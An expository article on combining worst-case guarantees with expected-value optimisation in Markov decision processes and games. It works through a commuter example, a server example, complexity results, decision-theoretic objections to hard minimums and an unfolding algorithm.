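# Guaranteeing a worst case while optimising the average in sequential decisions

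## Judging a plan against chance and against an opponent

In engineering and computer science, a controller is anything that makes a series of decisions in surroundings it does not fully control. The software behind a car's anti-lock brakes is one, and so is a person on the way to work. There are two standard ways to judge a controller's plan in advance. One is to assign probabilities to everything outside its control and calculate how well the plan does on average. The other is to let an imaginary opponent decide all of those things and calculate the worst result the opponent could cause. The mathematics of each test on its own is decades old. The question of how to find one plan that passes both is newer, and four computer scientists in Belgium gave it the form that most later work uses.

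*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) introduced the question with a commuter who has an important meeting and must reach work within 60 minutes, whatever happens on the way. The commuter would also like the journey to be short on average.

### The commuter's three options

The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The car takes one minute to reach the road, and then 20 minutes in light traffic, 30 in medium traffic or 70 in heavy traffic, with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The station is two minutes away. With probability 0.9 the train departs and reaches work 35 minutes later. With probability 0.1 there is a delay, which takes a minute and leaves the commuter in the waiting room. From there the commuter can wait three minutes and try again with the same odds, or go back home in two minutes.

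The car is fastest on average, taking 1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 33 minutes. But on one day in ten it takes 71 minutes and the commuter misses the meeting. The bicycle avoids this risk but takes 12 minutes longer on average. Bruyère and colleagues propose a third plan, in which the commuter tries the train and, after three delays in a row, goes home and cycles. This plan has four possible outcomes.

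| Delays | Minutes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 35 = 37 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 + (1 + 3) + 35 = 41 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 2 + (1 + 3) + (1 + 3) + 35 = 45 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 2 + (1 + 3) + (1 + 3) + 1 + 2 + 45 = 58 | 0.001 |

The longest journey takes 58 minutes, and the average is 33.3 + 3.69 + 0.405 + 0.058 = 37.453 minutes, so the plan is safe and beats the bicycle by more than seven minutes. The commuter is also right to give up after the third delay. Giving up after the first would raise the average to 38.3 minutes, and giving up after the second would raise it to about 37.5. Holding out for a fourth could make the journey take 62 minutes.

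(Other versions of the example carry slightly different numbers. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014), in *Expectations or Guarantees?*, give a longest journey of 59 minutes and an average of about 37.56. Those figures fit the weights in slides by Bruyère and colleagues from October 2013, where waiting takes four minutes and going home takes one. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, redrew the graph so that a delay costs three minutes in all, and get about 37.34.)

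### One graph, two readings

The commuter's options form a graph whose points are *states* (home, station, waiting room, traffic and work) and whose arrows are *moves*. Each move has a whole-number *weight*, here its duration in minutes. The controller picks the next move at home and in the waiting room, and the environment determines it at the station and in traffic. A *run* is an infinite path s₀ s₁ s₂ … through the graph. A journey that ends at work becomes infinite if the only move from work leads back to work, with weight zero. A *payoff* is a function f that gives every run a number, such as the minutes until the first arrival at work.

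A *strategy* σ is a rule that takes the history so far and returns the controller's next move, or a probability for each available move. Strategies differ in how much of the history they use. Bruyère and colleagues measure this by describing a strategy as a machine with a set of memory elements, one of which is the starting element. One rule updates the current element at each step, and another picks the move from the current element and the current state. A strategy that needs only one element is *memoryless*, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. A strategy with finitely many elements has *finite memory*, and some strategies need infinitely many. The train plan has four elements, the counts from zero to three. When the commuter is at home, the plan is to set off for the station if the count is zero and to take the bicycle if it is three.

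The two tests differ in how they treat the environment's states. The graph is a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if each of the environment's moves has a fixed probability, and a *two-player game* if an adversary picks the moves freely, with full knowledge of the history. An MDP is therefore the same game with the adversary restricted to one known, random, memoryless strategy, which is why some authors call MDPs one-and-a-half-player games.

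Definitions of the adversary differ in a way that matters later. Bruyère and colleagues allow the graph to contain moves with probability zero, because a statistical model of an environment may not cover everything the environment might do. These moves don't affect the average, but the adversary may use them. Randour, Raskin and Sankur let the adversary choose only outcomes with positive probability. In the commuter's graph every move has positive probability, so the two definitions agree.

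Each reading attaches a number to a strategy. Let Out(σ) be the set of all runs that can occur when the controller follows σ and the adversary does anything the graph permits. If f is a cost, so that small values are good, the *worst-case value* of σ is

W(σ) = sup { f(π) : π in Out(σ) },

the smallest number that no run exceeds. For a reward, where large values are good, the infimum takes the place of the supremum. On the other reading, the strategy and the MDP together determine a probability for every event, and the *expected value* is the average

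E(σ) = Σ Prob(π) · f(π)

over all runs π, with an integral in place of the sum when the runs are too many to list. For the train plan W is 58 and E is 37.453. The combined requirement, whose original name is the *beyond worst-case problem*, puts a threshold on each of these numbers and asks for one strategy that meets both.

A plan can have a finite average and an infinite worst case. Suppose the commuter goes to the station and waits, however often the train fails to leave. A journey with k delays takes 37 + 4k minutes and has probability 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ, so the average is about 37.44 minutes, slightly better than the plan with the bicycle in reserve. Yet W is infinite, because a long enough string of delays exceeds any deadline, and every finite string has positive probability. Out(σ) also contains the run in which the train never leaves. That run has probability zero and adds nothing to the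 average, but it is enough by itself to make the worst-case value infinite.

Randour (2016), in *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity*, says that whether a commuter should judge a plan by its average or its worst case depends on the decision. Someone choosing between a car and a yearly train pass will make the journey hundreds of times, so the average is close to what that person will experience. On the morning of an important meeting there is only one journey, and it makes sense to take an option that cannot fail even if it is slower on most days. Probabilities describe traffic well, and Randour introduces an opponent to compute a guarantee, not because other drivers are trying to make anyone late. This approach is best suited to designing controllers for power plants, brakes and railways, where engineers want a proof that the system behaves correctly under every possible sequence of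 outside events.

### Total cost and mean payoff

Most of the theory concerns two payoffs. The first is the commuter's. Given a set T of target states and strictly positive weights, the *total cost* of a run is the sum of its weights up to the first visit to T:

TC(π) = w(s₀, s₁) + w(s₁, s₂) + … + w(sₙ₋₁, sₙ), where sₙ is the first state of π in T,

and it is infinite if the run never reaches T. The literature also calls this the truncated sum, and calls the task of keeping it small the shortest path problem.

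The second payoff suits systems that have no finishing line, such as a server or a power plant. The *mean payoff* of a run is its long-run average weight per step:

MP(π) = lim inf, as n → ∞, of (1/n) · [w(s₀, s₁) + … + w(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)].

The definition uses the lower limit because the running average may never converge. For example, a run might earn 1 for one step, 0 for the next ten, 1 for the next hundred, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the last. Its running average keeps swinging between values near 0.91 and values near 0.09, so its mean payoff is the lower figure. Mean payoff also ignores any finite beginning. A controller that loses money for a million steps and then earns 2 per step forever has a mean payoff of 2. Total cost does include the beginning, so every minute spent at the station adds to it.

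Randour gives the example of a robot lawnmower whose actions should take less than 10 time units each on long-run average. (Less time is better, so the signs reverse.) On a sunny day the mower can cut the grass slowly, in 10 units, or fast, in 2. Fast mowing is noisy and may wake a cat, which attacks the mower, stops the cutting and causes repairs that take 40 units. If the cat attacked one time in twenty, fast mowing would average about 4 units and would look clearly better, fuel and battery aside. But Randour's controller never mows fast, because it has to work against an adversary that can send the cat every time, so that the grass never gets cut.

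### Neither test alone needs memory

For total cost, the best strategy under either test comes from working backwards from the target. Let v(s) be the best achievable value from state s, with v = 0 at work. At one of the controller's states,

v(s) = the minimum over moves (s, s′) of w(s, s′) + v(s′).

The equations for chance and for an opponent differ only at the environment's states. Against chance, v(s) is the average of w(s, s′) + v(s′) over the possible moves, weighted by their probabilities. Against an opponent, v(s) is the maximum of that sum over the same moves. For the commuter, the equations give these values, in minutes remaining.

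| State | Against chance | Against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 32 | 70 |
| Station | 35.1 | 48 |
| Waiting room | 35 (go home) | 47 (go home) |
| Home | 33 (car) | 45 (bicycle) |

Randour, Raskin and Sankur describe how to solve each version in general. For the average, they first remove every state with no path to the target, since the expected cost from there is infinite. They then turn the equations into a linear programme, which maximises the sum of the values v(s) subject to linear inequalities that stop each v(s) from exceeding what any action available in s would give. For the worst case, they compute the best bound that the controller can force within one step, then within two, and so on up to the number of states. They can stop there because all weights are positive, so the controller gains nothing by returning to a state, and a controller that cannot avoid doing so may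 never reach the target.

In both versions, the solution gives one best move for each state. Such a strategy is called memoryless, and no strategy with memory does better, because the time already spent adds the same amount to every option. When the commuter is at home with 13 minutes already gone, driving still gives the best average and cycling still gives the best worst case.

Memoryless strategies also suffice for mean payoff, though the proof is harder. *Faster Algorithms for Mean Payoff Games* credits Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski with showing that each player in a game has a memoryless strategy that secures the best value that player can guarantee. In an MDP, some memoryless strategy achieves the highest expected mean payoff, and linear programming finds it.

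With the deadline restored, cycling is the only memoryless strategy that is certain to meet it. A memoryless commuter keeps no record of the past and so must do the same thing on every visit to home. Driving can take 71 minutes. If the commuter always walks to the station, the delays can continue without end, whether the commuter waits there or keeps going home and coming back. Tossing a coin each time does not help, since the coin can always come up the wrong way. The best average a memoryless commuter can achieve while guaranteeing the deadline is therefore the 45 minutes it takes to cycle. The train plan, which counts up to three delays, averages 37.453 minutes.

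In the table, the train is not the best choice from home in either column, yet the safe plan with the best average starts with it. Solving the two problems separately and choosing between their answers in each state therefore cannot produce this plan. The sunk-cost argument also fails, because the time already lost now determines which options are still safe. In the same waiting room, the commuter can safely wait after one delay, but waiting after three would risk the meeting.

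### How hard the questions are

Results in this field usually come with a statement of how much computation they need. These statements classify yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a strategy with a worst case of at most 60 minutes?" A question belongs to the class **P** if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the length of the input. It belongs to **NP** if every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard, and to **coNP** if every "no" has such a proof. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Almost all specialists expect that no such algorithm exists, but whether P equals NP was still an open question in November 2026 (Fortnow 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*).

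For total cost with positive weights, the worst-case test and the expected-value test are each in P on their own. The expected-value test for mean payoff is also in P. For the worst case of mean payoff, the best classification for a long time was NP ∩ coNP, the class of questions where both yes and no answers have short proofs. This follows from the memoryless result. If the controller can keep the long-run average above the threshold, it can do so with a memoryless strategy, which can be written as a list with one move per state. Once those moves are fixed, only the adversary has choices left, and checking the claim means finding the cycle with the lowest average weight, which can be done quickly. If the controller can't do it, a memoryless strategy for the adversary proves that in the same way. *Universal Graphs and Mean Payoff Games* (2020) points out that a problem in both classes is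 unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, since NP and coNP would then be equal. Many people took this as a hint that a fast algorithm existed, but for decades nobody found one.

By 7 October 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts by an internal OpenAI model, listed quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games. The running time of such algorithms grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. On 28 November, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reported a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, where a controller, an adversary and chance all move in full view. Mean-payoff games reduce to these games, so their worst-case question is now in P. The main papers on the combined requirement are older and state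 their results in terms of NP ∩ coNP.

The last term is **pseudo-polynomial time**. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm takes a number of steps polynomial in the numerical *value* of the weights and thresholds, whereas a truly polynomial algorithm takes a number of steps polynomial in how many digits are needed to write them down. For example, an algorithm that keeps one table row for each minute up to the deadline needs about 60 rows for the commuter. If the deadline is a million minutes, it needs a million rows, although the deadline has grown only from two digits to seven. Each further digit makes the table ten times longer. Such an algorithm is practical when the numbers are small and impractical when they are large, and the same is true of a strategy that has to remember the elapsed time.

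## The combined requirement and the case for it

The commuter has a fixed deadline and wants the lowest average that respects it. Bruyère and colleagues turn this into a yes-or-no question by putting a number on the average as well. Their definition starts from a graph, a starting state, a payoff f for which larger values are better, and a *nominal model*, which is a stochastic description of how the environment usually behaves. It adds two rational numbers, the *worst-case threshold* μ and the *expectation threshold* ν. The question is whether the controller has a finite-memory strategy σ such that

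f(π) > μ for every run π in Out(σ), and

E(σ) > ν when the environment follows the nominal model.

The same strategy has to satisfy both inequalities, which are reversed for a cost such as travel time. With μ = 60 minutes, the commuter's answer is yes for ν = 38, because the train plan with the bicycle in reserve averages 37.453 minutes, and no for ν = 37. In the *synthesis* version of the problem, a yes answer must come with a strategy that meets both requirements. Bruyère and colleagues require the strategy to use finite memory so that an engineer can build the controller.

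The nominal model may have finite memory. For instance, one delay might make the next more likely. Bruyère and colleagues handle this by making one copy of each state for each possible memory value. The probabilities then depend only on the current copy, so the result is an ordinary MDP, and the adversary gains no extra power.

The question is only new when ν is greater than μ. Suppose that μ is 5 and ν is 3. If every run pays more than 5, the average is also more than 5, so the second line follows from the first. What remains is the ordinary worst-case problem. (For costs, the interesting case is ν below μ.)

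Moves of probability zero affect only the first line. Suppose the cycle path crosses a swing bridge that has never opened during the morning rush, and that an opening would add 20 minutes to the journey. A nominal model built from past mornings gives this event probability zero, so the bicycle still averages 45 minutes. But the adversary may open the bridge, so the bicycle's worst case becomes 65 minutes. The train plan fails too, because it falls back on the bicycle and its longest journey is now 78 minutes. No plan can guarantee the 60-minute deadline any more, although every average is unchanged.

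### A server with two configurations

The two thresholds can also concern different quantities. Clemente and Raskin (2015), in *Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives*, describe a server that handles a stream of two types of task and can run in either of two configurations. I will call the tasks light and heavy, and the configurations slow and fast.

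Under the nominal model, each task is light or heavy with probability ½. The table lists the time and then the energy each task takes, and the extra time and energy needed to switch into a configuration.

| Configuration | Light task | Heavy task | Switching into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30, 2 | 60, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Fast | 2, 10 | 8, 20 | 8, 6 |

The server must keep its long-run time per task at 24 or less whatever tasks arrive, and should use little energy on average. Staying slow uses 3 units of energy per task on average, but an adversary that sends only heavy tasks can raise the time to 60. Staying fast keeps the time at 8 or less but uses 15 units of energy.

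Clemente and Raskin consider a repeating cycle of α tasks in the slow configuration and β in the fast one. In the worst case every task is heavy, so the slow block takes 4 + 60α units of time and the fast block takes 8 + 8β. Dividing by the number of tasks gives

worst-case time per task = (60α + 8β + 12) / (α + β).

Under the nominal model a task uses 3 units of energy on average in the slow configuration and 15 in the fast one. The two blocks therefore use 2 + 3α and 6 + 15β, and

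expected energy per task = (3α + 15β + 8) / (α + β).

| α | β | Worst-case time | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 23.3 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 24 | 11.9 |
| 9 | 21 | 24 | 11.7 |

Clemente and Raskin use the cycle with α = 1 and β = 3, which saves only one unit of energy compared with staying fast. The cycle with α = 3 and β = 8 is better on both time and energy because it spreads the switching overhead over eleven tasks instead of four. Longer cycles reduce the overhead per task further. If the time stays at 24, the share of slow tasks approaches 4/13 and the energy approaches 3 × 4/13 + 15 × 9/13 = 147/13, or about 11.3.

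No fixed cycle reaches 147/13 exactly, since every cycle includes some switching, but a long enough cycle gets below any energy threshold greater than 147/13. Bruyère and colleagues chose strict inequalities because of cases like this. The answer is then yes for any threshold above 147/13 and no at 147/13 itself, and the proofs need no small error term.

A fixed cycle is also wasteful, because it allows for heavy tasks even when half of the tasks are light. Under the nominal model the average time is 45 in the slow configuration and 5 in the fast one, so a server that handles 47.5% of its tasks slowly averages 24 units of time and 9.3 of energy, ignoring switching. A theorem of Clemente and Raskin implies that a controller can get arbitrarily close to 9.3 and still guarantee the time limit on every run. To do so, it has to track which tasks arrive and use the fast configuration to make up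 lost time. The guarantee still raises energy use, since the server would use 3 units without it, but much of the gap between 9.3 and 14 comes from the fixed cycle.

### A statistical ancestor

Statisticians had a one-shot version of the idea sixty years earlier. In Abraham Wald's minimax theory, a statistician chooses the procedure with the smallest maximum risk, where *risk* means the expected loss in a given state of the world. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a less strict rule. The statistician considers every procedure whose maximum risk exceeds the minimax value by no more than a chosen amount, and picks the one with the lowest average risk under a prior distribution guessed from past experience. Hodges and Lehmann called the result a restricted Bayes solution.

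Suppose a factory has to decide what to do with a batch of parts. Judging from experience, one batch in ten is bad.

| Action | Loss if good | Loss if bad | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at once | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Test a sample | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Test every part | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Testing every part is the minimax choice, with a maximum risk of 4. Shipping at once has the lowest average loss. If the factory will accept a maximum risk of up to 6, the restricted Bayes choice is to test a sample.

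However, Hodges and Lehmann's cap limits the expected loss in the worst state of the world, whereas Bruyère and colleagues' threshold μ limits the loss on every single run. Suppose the factory raises the cap to 7. The best rule is then to ship at once with probability ¼ and otherwise test a sample. The expected loss for a bad batch is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 = 7, which meets the cap, and the average loss falls to 2.05. But the loss is 10 whenever the factory ships a bad batch at once, so a limit of 7 on every run would rule out shipping at once even with a small probability.

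### Other ways of limiting risk

Most other rules for avoiding bad results use only the probabilities in the nominal model. The commuter's plans show how much difference this makes. The table below includes the plan of waiting for the train however long it takes, with no bicycle in reserve.

| Plan | Average | Variance | Chance of more than 60 minutes | Average of the worst 1% | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
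| Car | 33 | 176 | 0.1 | 71 | 71 |
| Train, bicycle after three delays | 37.453 | 2.25 | 0 | 46.3 | 58 |
| Train, no reserve | 37.444 | 1.98 | 0.000001 | 45.4 | No limit |
| Bicycle | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

**Variance penalties** lower a plan's score more when its results vary more. The train without a reserve has a lower average and a lower variance than the train with one. Any such penalty therefore puts it ahead, even though it is the only plan in the table with no limit on how late the commuter can be.

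**Conditional value at risk** is the average result within a chosen worst fraction of cases, here the worst hundredth. Although it covers only the worst cases, it is also better for the train without a reserve, at 45.4 minutes against 46.3 for the train with one. The very long delays are so rare that they barely affect the average, even within that hundredth.

**Chance constraints** limit the probability of a bad result. If the commuter accepts one late arrival in a thousand journeys, the train without a reserve easily meets the limit, because the commuter is late only after six delays in a row. Bruyère and colleagues point out that such constraints make bad results unlikely but still possible, and do not by themselves ensure a good average. Setting the permitted probability to zero guarantees with probability one that the bad result is avoided, but this guarantee does not cover moves that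 the nominal model leaves out.

A **weighted sum** of the worst case and the average takes the adversary into account, but it lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. Suppose the longest journey has weight λ and the average has weight 1 − λ. The car has the lowest total when λ is below about 0.20, and the bicycle has the lowest when λ is above 0.57. Between those values, the lowest total comes from the train plan that gives up after a single delay, which averages 38.3 minutes and takes at most 50. No weight selects the plan with three delays, although it has the best average of all the plans that meet the deadline. Weighted sums can miss such a plan because, on a graph of worst case against average, it lies above the straight line between two other plans, even when one of those two breaks the deadline.

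Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* deals with a decision-maker who has a set of possible probability distributions instead of one. Under **maxmin expected utility**, as *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes it, the decision-maker works out the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the set and compares the options by their lowest values. These values are still averages. Suppose the chance of heavy traffic could be anything from 0.1 to 0.2, with medium traffic correspondingly less likely. At worst, the car averages 1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 37 minutes. This still beats the train, so if utility falls steadily with time, the commuter takes the car under this rule, even though the trip may take 71 minutes.

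### The argument for a hard minimum

None of this proves that anyone should want a limit that holds on every run. The argument for one needs four premises.

1. A result below μ is a failure that no gain elsewhere can make up for.
2. The nominal model is not reliable enough about rare events to show that failure is too unlikely to matter.
3. Some strategy keeps every run above μ.
4. Above μ, a higher payoff is better, and the nominal model is a fair guide to what will happen on average.

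It follows that the controller should look for the highest expected payoff among the strategies that never fall below μ.

An algorithm can solve the two-player game to check whether a safe strategy exists. The other premises are judgements about the application. We can reasonably rely on the nominal model for the average while distrusting it about failures, because a commuter learns a good deal about ordinary traffic from a year of journeys but very little about events that happen once a century.

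The first two premises reflect two different reasons for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes *ambiguity aversion*, where people lack precise probabilities and decide as if the odds were unfavourable, from *risk avoidance*, where they give more weight to the worse scenarios. A designer with excellent data could drop the premise about unreliable probabilities and still want a hard minimum, but the whole case would then rest on the claim that nothing makes up for failure.

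That claim has been criticised in political philosophy. John Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose the arrangement with the best worst position. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* quotes one of his assumptions, that the person choosing "cares very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum. It objects that Rawls himself treats a life plan as a mosaic of smaller plans that can succeed or fail separately, so a life is not all-or-nothing. The combined requirement does not assume that people are indifferent to gains above the minimum, since it includes the expectation threshold to capture those gains. But it does assume that missing μ, even slightly, is close to complete failure. That is plausible for an important meeting, but less so for a server whose tasks take 24.1 units of time instead of 24.

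### Tiny probabilities

A hard minimum can greatly worsen average performance. If the car took five minutes on all but one morning in a billion, and 71 minutes on that one, the commuter with a 60-minute deadline would still have to take the train.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, makes this kind of objection to every theory in which one consideration outranks another regardless of the amounts. If any chance of violating the higher consideration rules out an action, the theory becomes absurdly demanding, because almost any action has some chance of violating almost anything. A person who must never break a promise could not safely do anything, since any action might break a forgotten promise. If only violations that are certain to happen count, the theory hardly ever applies.

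Huemer argues that ignoring risks below some small limit does not solve the problem either. Suppose the limit is 1% and two actions each carry an independent 0.6% risk. Each is acceptable alone, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, so doing both is forbidden. Huemer's own example is criminal justice. A court that requires absolute certainty can never convict anyone, and a system of courts that requires less will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

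Part of the answer is that the combined requirement applies to whole strategies, so a limit on risk already counts both actions together. But someone still has to decide where a strategy begins and ends. If the commuter accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of being late on each journey, the chance of at least one late arrival over 250 working days is about 22%. A limit of zero avoids this problem, because if no single journey can be late, no journey in the year can be late. This seems to me the best technical reason for choosing zero over a very small number.

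The requirement can also be satisfied in some cases, because the adversary can use only the finite list of moves in the graph. That list does not include every event with a nonzero probability. The commuter's graph, for example, leaves out earthquakes. Whether leaving them out is legitimate is a separate question.

*Security and Potential Level Preferences with Thresholds* reports that experiments go against theories in which people always give special weight to the worst possible outcome. People systematically violate these theories when bad or good outcomes have low probability, and the paper suggests that they only notice such outcomes when the probability is above some threshold. This evidence about how people choose does not settle whether a brake controller should choose the same way.

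### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory includes an axiom called *continuity*. Under this axiom, if a rational person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which they are indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose A is arriving after 44 minutes, B is arriving after 45, and C is missing the meeting. A commuter with a hard deadline rejects the gamble at every p below 1, and so violates the axiom.

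Defenders of continuity often reply that everyone takes such gambles, for example by crossing a busy road to save a little money. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, answer that this does not show that refusing them would be unreasonable. They take more seriously the objection that someone who keeps refusing tiny risks may give up large gains in the long run to avoid a total risk that is still very small. They reply that a refusal can be reasonable as a single decision even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy.

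That reply helps a commuter with one important meeting. It does not help the designer of a controller that will run millions of times, because the designer is choosing a policy for all of those runs. The designer can at least calculate how much time the policy adds. Keeping the bicycle in reserve lengthens the average train journey by about half a second. Over a million journeys, this adds roughly 143 hours and prevents one late arrival on average. The extra time would not be justified for most meetings, but it would be well justified for a reactor that has to shut down in time.

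It is also hard to give up continuity only for extreme cases. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson imagines outcomes ranked in small steps from excellent to catastrophic, and a person who accepts continuity only between neighbours. The person is indifferent between the second-best outcome and some gamble between the best and the third-best. If a higher chance of the best outcome can always compensate for making the gamble's worse outcome one step worse, this change can be repeated until the worse outcome is the catastrophe. Since indifference carries over from one step to the next, the person ends up accepting some risk of catastrophe for the smallest possible improvement.

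Stefánsson blocks this chain by allowing the trades only among outcomes that are not catastrophic. The combined requirement has the same structure, with ordinary averaging above μ and no trades across μ. But Stefánsson also considers a principle on which a large enough improvement can justify some risk of catastrophe, and thinks it is too extreme to reject this principle, as a hard minimum does. So the continuity objection does not show that a hard minimum is incoherent, but a hard minimum is at the far end of the views that people who reject continuity might hold.

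Other theories depart from expected utility less sharply. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) derives from new axioms rules with two terms that both affect the decision, one for expected utility and one for the desire to avoid a catastrophe. *A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria* gives axioms for rules that increase with both the expected utility and the minimum utility, and also discusses a version in which one takes strict priority over the other. Both papers apply their rules to the Allais paradox, in which people give certainty more weight than expected utility allows.

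A closer relative is the *lexical utility* model of Bartha, DesRoches and Steel, which Stefánsson examines in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. The model first compares the options' probabilities of catastrophe and uses ordinary expected utility only to break ties. It satisfies every axiom of expected utility except continuity. Unlike the combined requirement, it still gives advice when no option is safe, recommending the one with the lowest risk of catastrophe. Its proponents defend it partly on practical grounds. They argue that when nobody can specify the probabilities precisely, a simple rule with strict priorities may produce better results than a theoretically superior one that needs exact numbers. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) likewise argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

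### Who lists the moves

The guarantee depends on a graph that somebody has to draw. Stefánsson's example is a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown early in a pandemic. Its health experts agree that without one, at most x − 1 additional patients will need intensive care, and the government has set the threshold for catastrophe at x. It is about to decide that the economic gain from staying open is worth the risk. Then another expert, whom everyone regards as the least trustworthy, predicts x patients. There is some chance that he is right, so under the lexical rule no economic gain can now justify staying open.

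The combined requirement is at least as exposed to this. A forgotten rare event usually has little effect on an estimate of the average, but it can make a guarantee worthless. The late expert would not need to name a probability, since the adversary can use a move that has none. In the commuter's case, somebody only has to mention the swing bridge. If it opened on one morning in ten thousand, it would add 0.002 minutes to the bicycle's average and 20 minutes to its worst case.

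A common reply is that only plausible events belong on the list. Hopster discusses several versions of this condition in debates about the precautionary principle, which recommends action against serious threats before the science is certain. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to realistic outcomes. This condition would probably exclude the fringe expert's prediction, but it brings back a judgement about likelihood that the worst-case test was supposed to avoid. In engineering, the more modest reply is that the guarantee's assumptions are explicit in the graph. Someone who thinks the bridge might open can add that move, rerun the algorithm and see whether a safe plan remains.

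In the lockdown example, a single patient can also make a large difference to what should be done. Stefánsson accepts that some harms may be all-or-nothing, such as human extinction or the collapse of an ecosystem, but the harm from intensive care cases is a matter of degree. He argues that making the threshold vague does not solve the problem, because it can lead to cyclical choices or to situations where no option is permissible.

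A designer can make the choice of μ less arbitrary by solving the problem for several values and comparing the results. As fixed cycles get longer, the server's energy approaches about 11.3 with a time limit of 24 and about 11.1 with a limit of 25, so the exact limit matters little. But for the commuter, whose journeys must take strictly less than μ, lowering μ from 72 minutes to 71 rules out the car and raises the best average from 33 minutes to more than 37.

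## Reaching a target before a deadline

For total cost, the only part of a run's past that matters to a deadline is the cost accumulated so far. Bruyère and colleagues' algorithm therefore records this amount in the states, which splits the combined requirement into two ordinary problems that a designer can solve in order, first a game and then an MDP.

Both thresholds are upper limits here, μ on the cost of every run and ν on the average.

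### The unfolding algorithm

1. Make a copy (s, u) of each state s for each cost u from 0 to μ − 1, where u is the cost so far. Add one more copy, (s, ⊤), for runs that have already spent μ or more. A move from s to s′ with weight w becomes a move from (s, u) to (s′, u + w), or to (s′, ⊤) if u + w is μ or more.
2. Find the copies from which the controller can force the run to the target in time. Start with the set of all target copies whose cost is below μ. Add each controller's copy that has at least one move into the set, and each environment's copy whose moves *all* lead into the set, including moves of probability zero. Repeat until nothing changes. The result is the *attractor* of the on-time target copies.
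3. Delete every copy outside the attractor. If this removes the starting copy (s₀, 0), stop, because no strategy meets the deadline.
4. Put the nominal model's probabilities back at the environment's remaining copies, which turns the graph into an MDP.
5. Compute the lowest expected cost of reaching the target in this MDP, and compare it with ν.

After step 3 the controller cannot make an unsafe choice, because the algorithm has deleted all of them. The adversary has lost nothing, since an environment's copy stays only if all of its moves do. Every move adds at least 1 to the cost, and no remaining copy has a cost above μ − 1, so a run must reach the target within μ − 1 moves. In the other direction, a strategy that can enter a deleted copy gives the adversary a way to make it late. The strategies on the remaining graph are therefore exactly the strategies that meet the deadline in the original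 one, and step 5 can minimise the average without thinking about the deadline again. (A long-run average needs a different method, because there is no obvious finite graph that contains all the safe strategies and no others.)

For total cost, step 2 also has a shorter form. Let W(s) be the lowest cost that the controller can guarantee from state s. The copy (s, u) is safe exactly when u + W(s) < μ. One number per state therefore describes the safe region, and the ordinary worst-case algorithm finds these numbers in polynomial time. For example, the commuter can guarantee reaching work within 47 minutes from the waiting room, so it is safe to be there up to minute 12. Optimising the average takes more computation, because two copies of the same state can have different safe choices ahead of them and the algorithm must compute a separate expected cost for each.

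### Three states and a growing memory

Bruyère and colleagues use a family of very small graphs to show how much memory a strategy may need. Each graph has a start, a target and one state for the environment. At the start, the controller can try for the target or take a sure exit. A try costs 2 and reaches the target with probability ½; otherwise the run returns to the start. The exit always reaches the target and costs ⌊μ/2⌋, where μ is the deadline and can be 13, 17, 21 and so on.

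For μ = 13 the exit costs 6, and the unfolding has 3 × 14 = 42 copies. Being at the start is safe as long as u + 6 < 13, so the controller must take the exit once it has spent 6. Working backwards from there gives the best average at each earlier visit:

- with 6 spent, the exit is the only safe move, and it costs 6;
- with 4 spent, a try averages 2 + ½ × 6 = 5, which beats the exit;
- with 2 spent, a try averages 2 + ½ × 5 = 4.5;
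- with nothing spent, a try averages 2 + ½ × 4.5 = 4.25.

There is also a direct formula. If the controller allows itself n tries before the exit, it makes the first try for certain, the second with probability ½, the third with probability ¼, and so on. The tries therefore cost 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) on average. The controller needs the exit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

expected cost = 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + 2⁻ⁿ⌊μ/2⌋.

| Tries before the exit | Expected cost | Worst case |
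|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 12 |
| 4 | 4.125 | 14 (too late) |

Another try lowers the average time whenever the exit takes more than 4, which is the average time for trying for ever. The best safe strategy therefore makes ⌊μ/4⌋ tries, the most the deadline allows.

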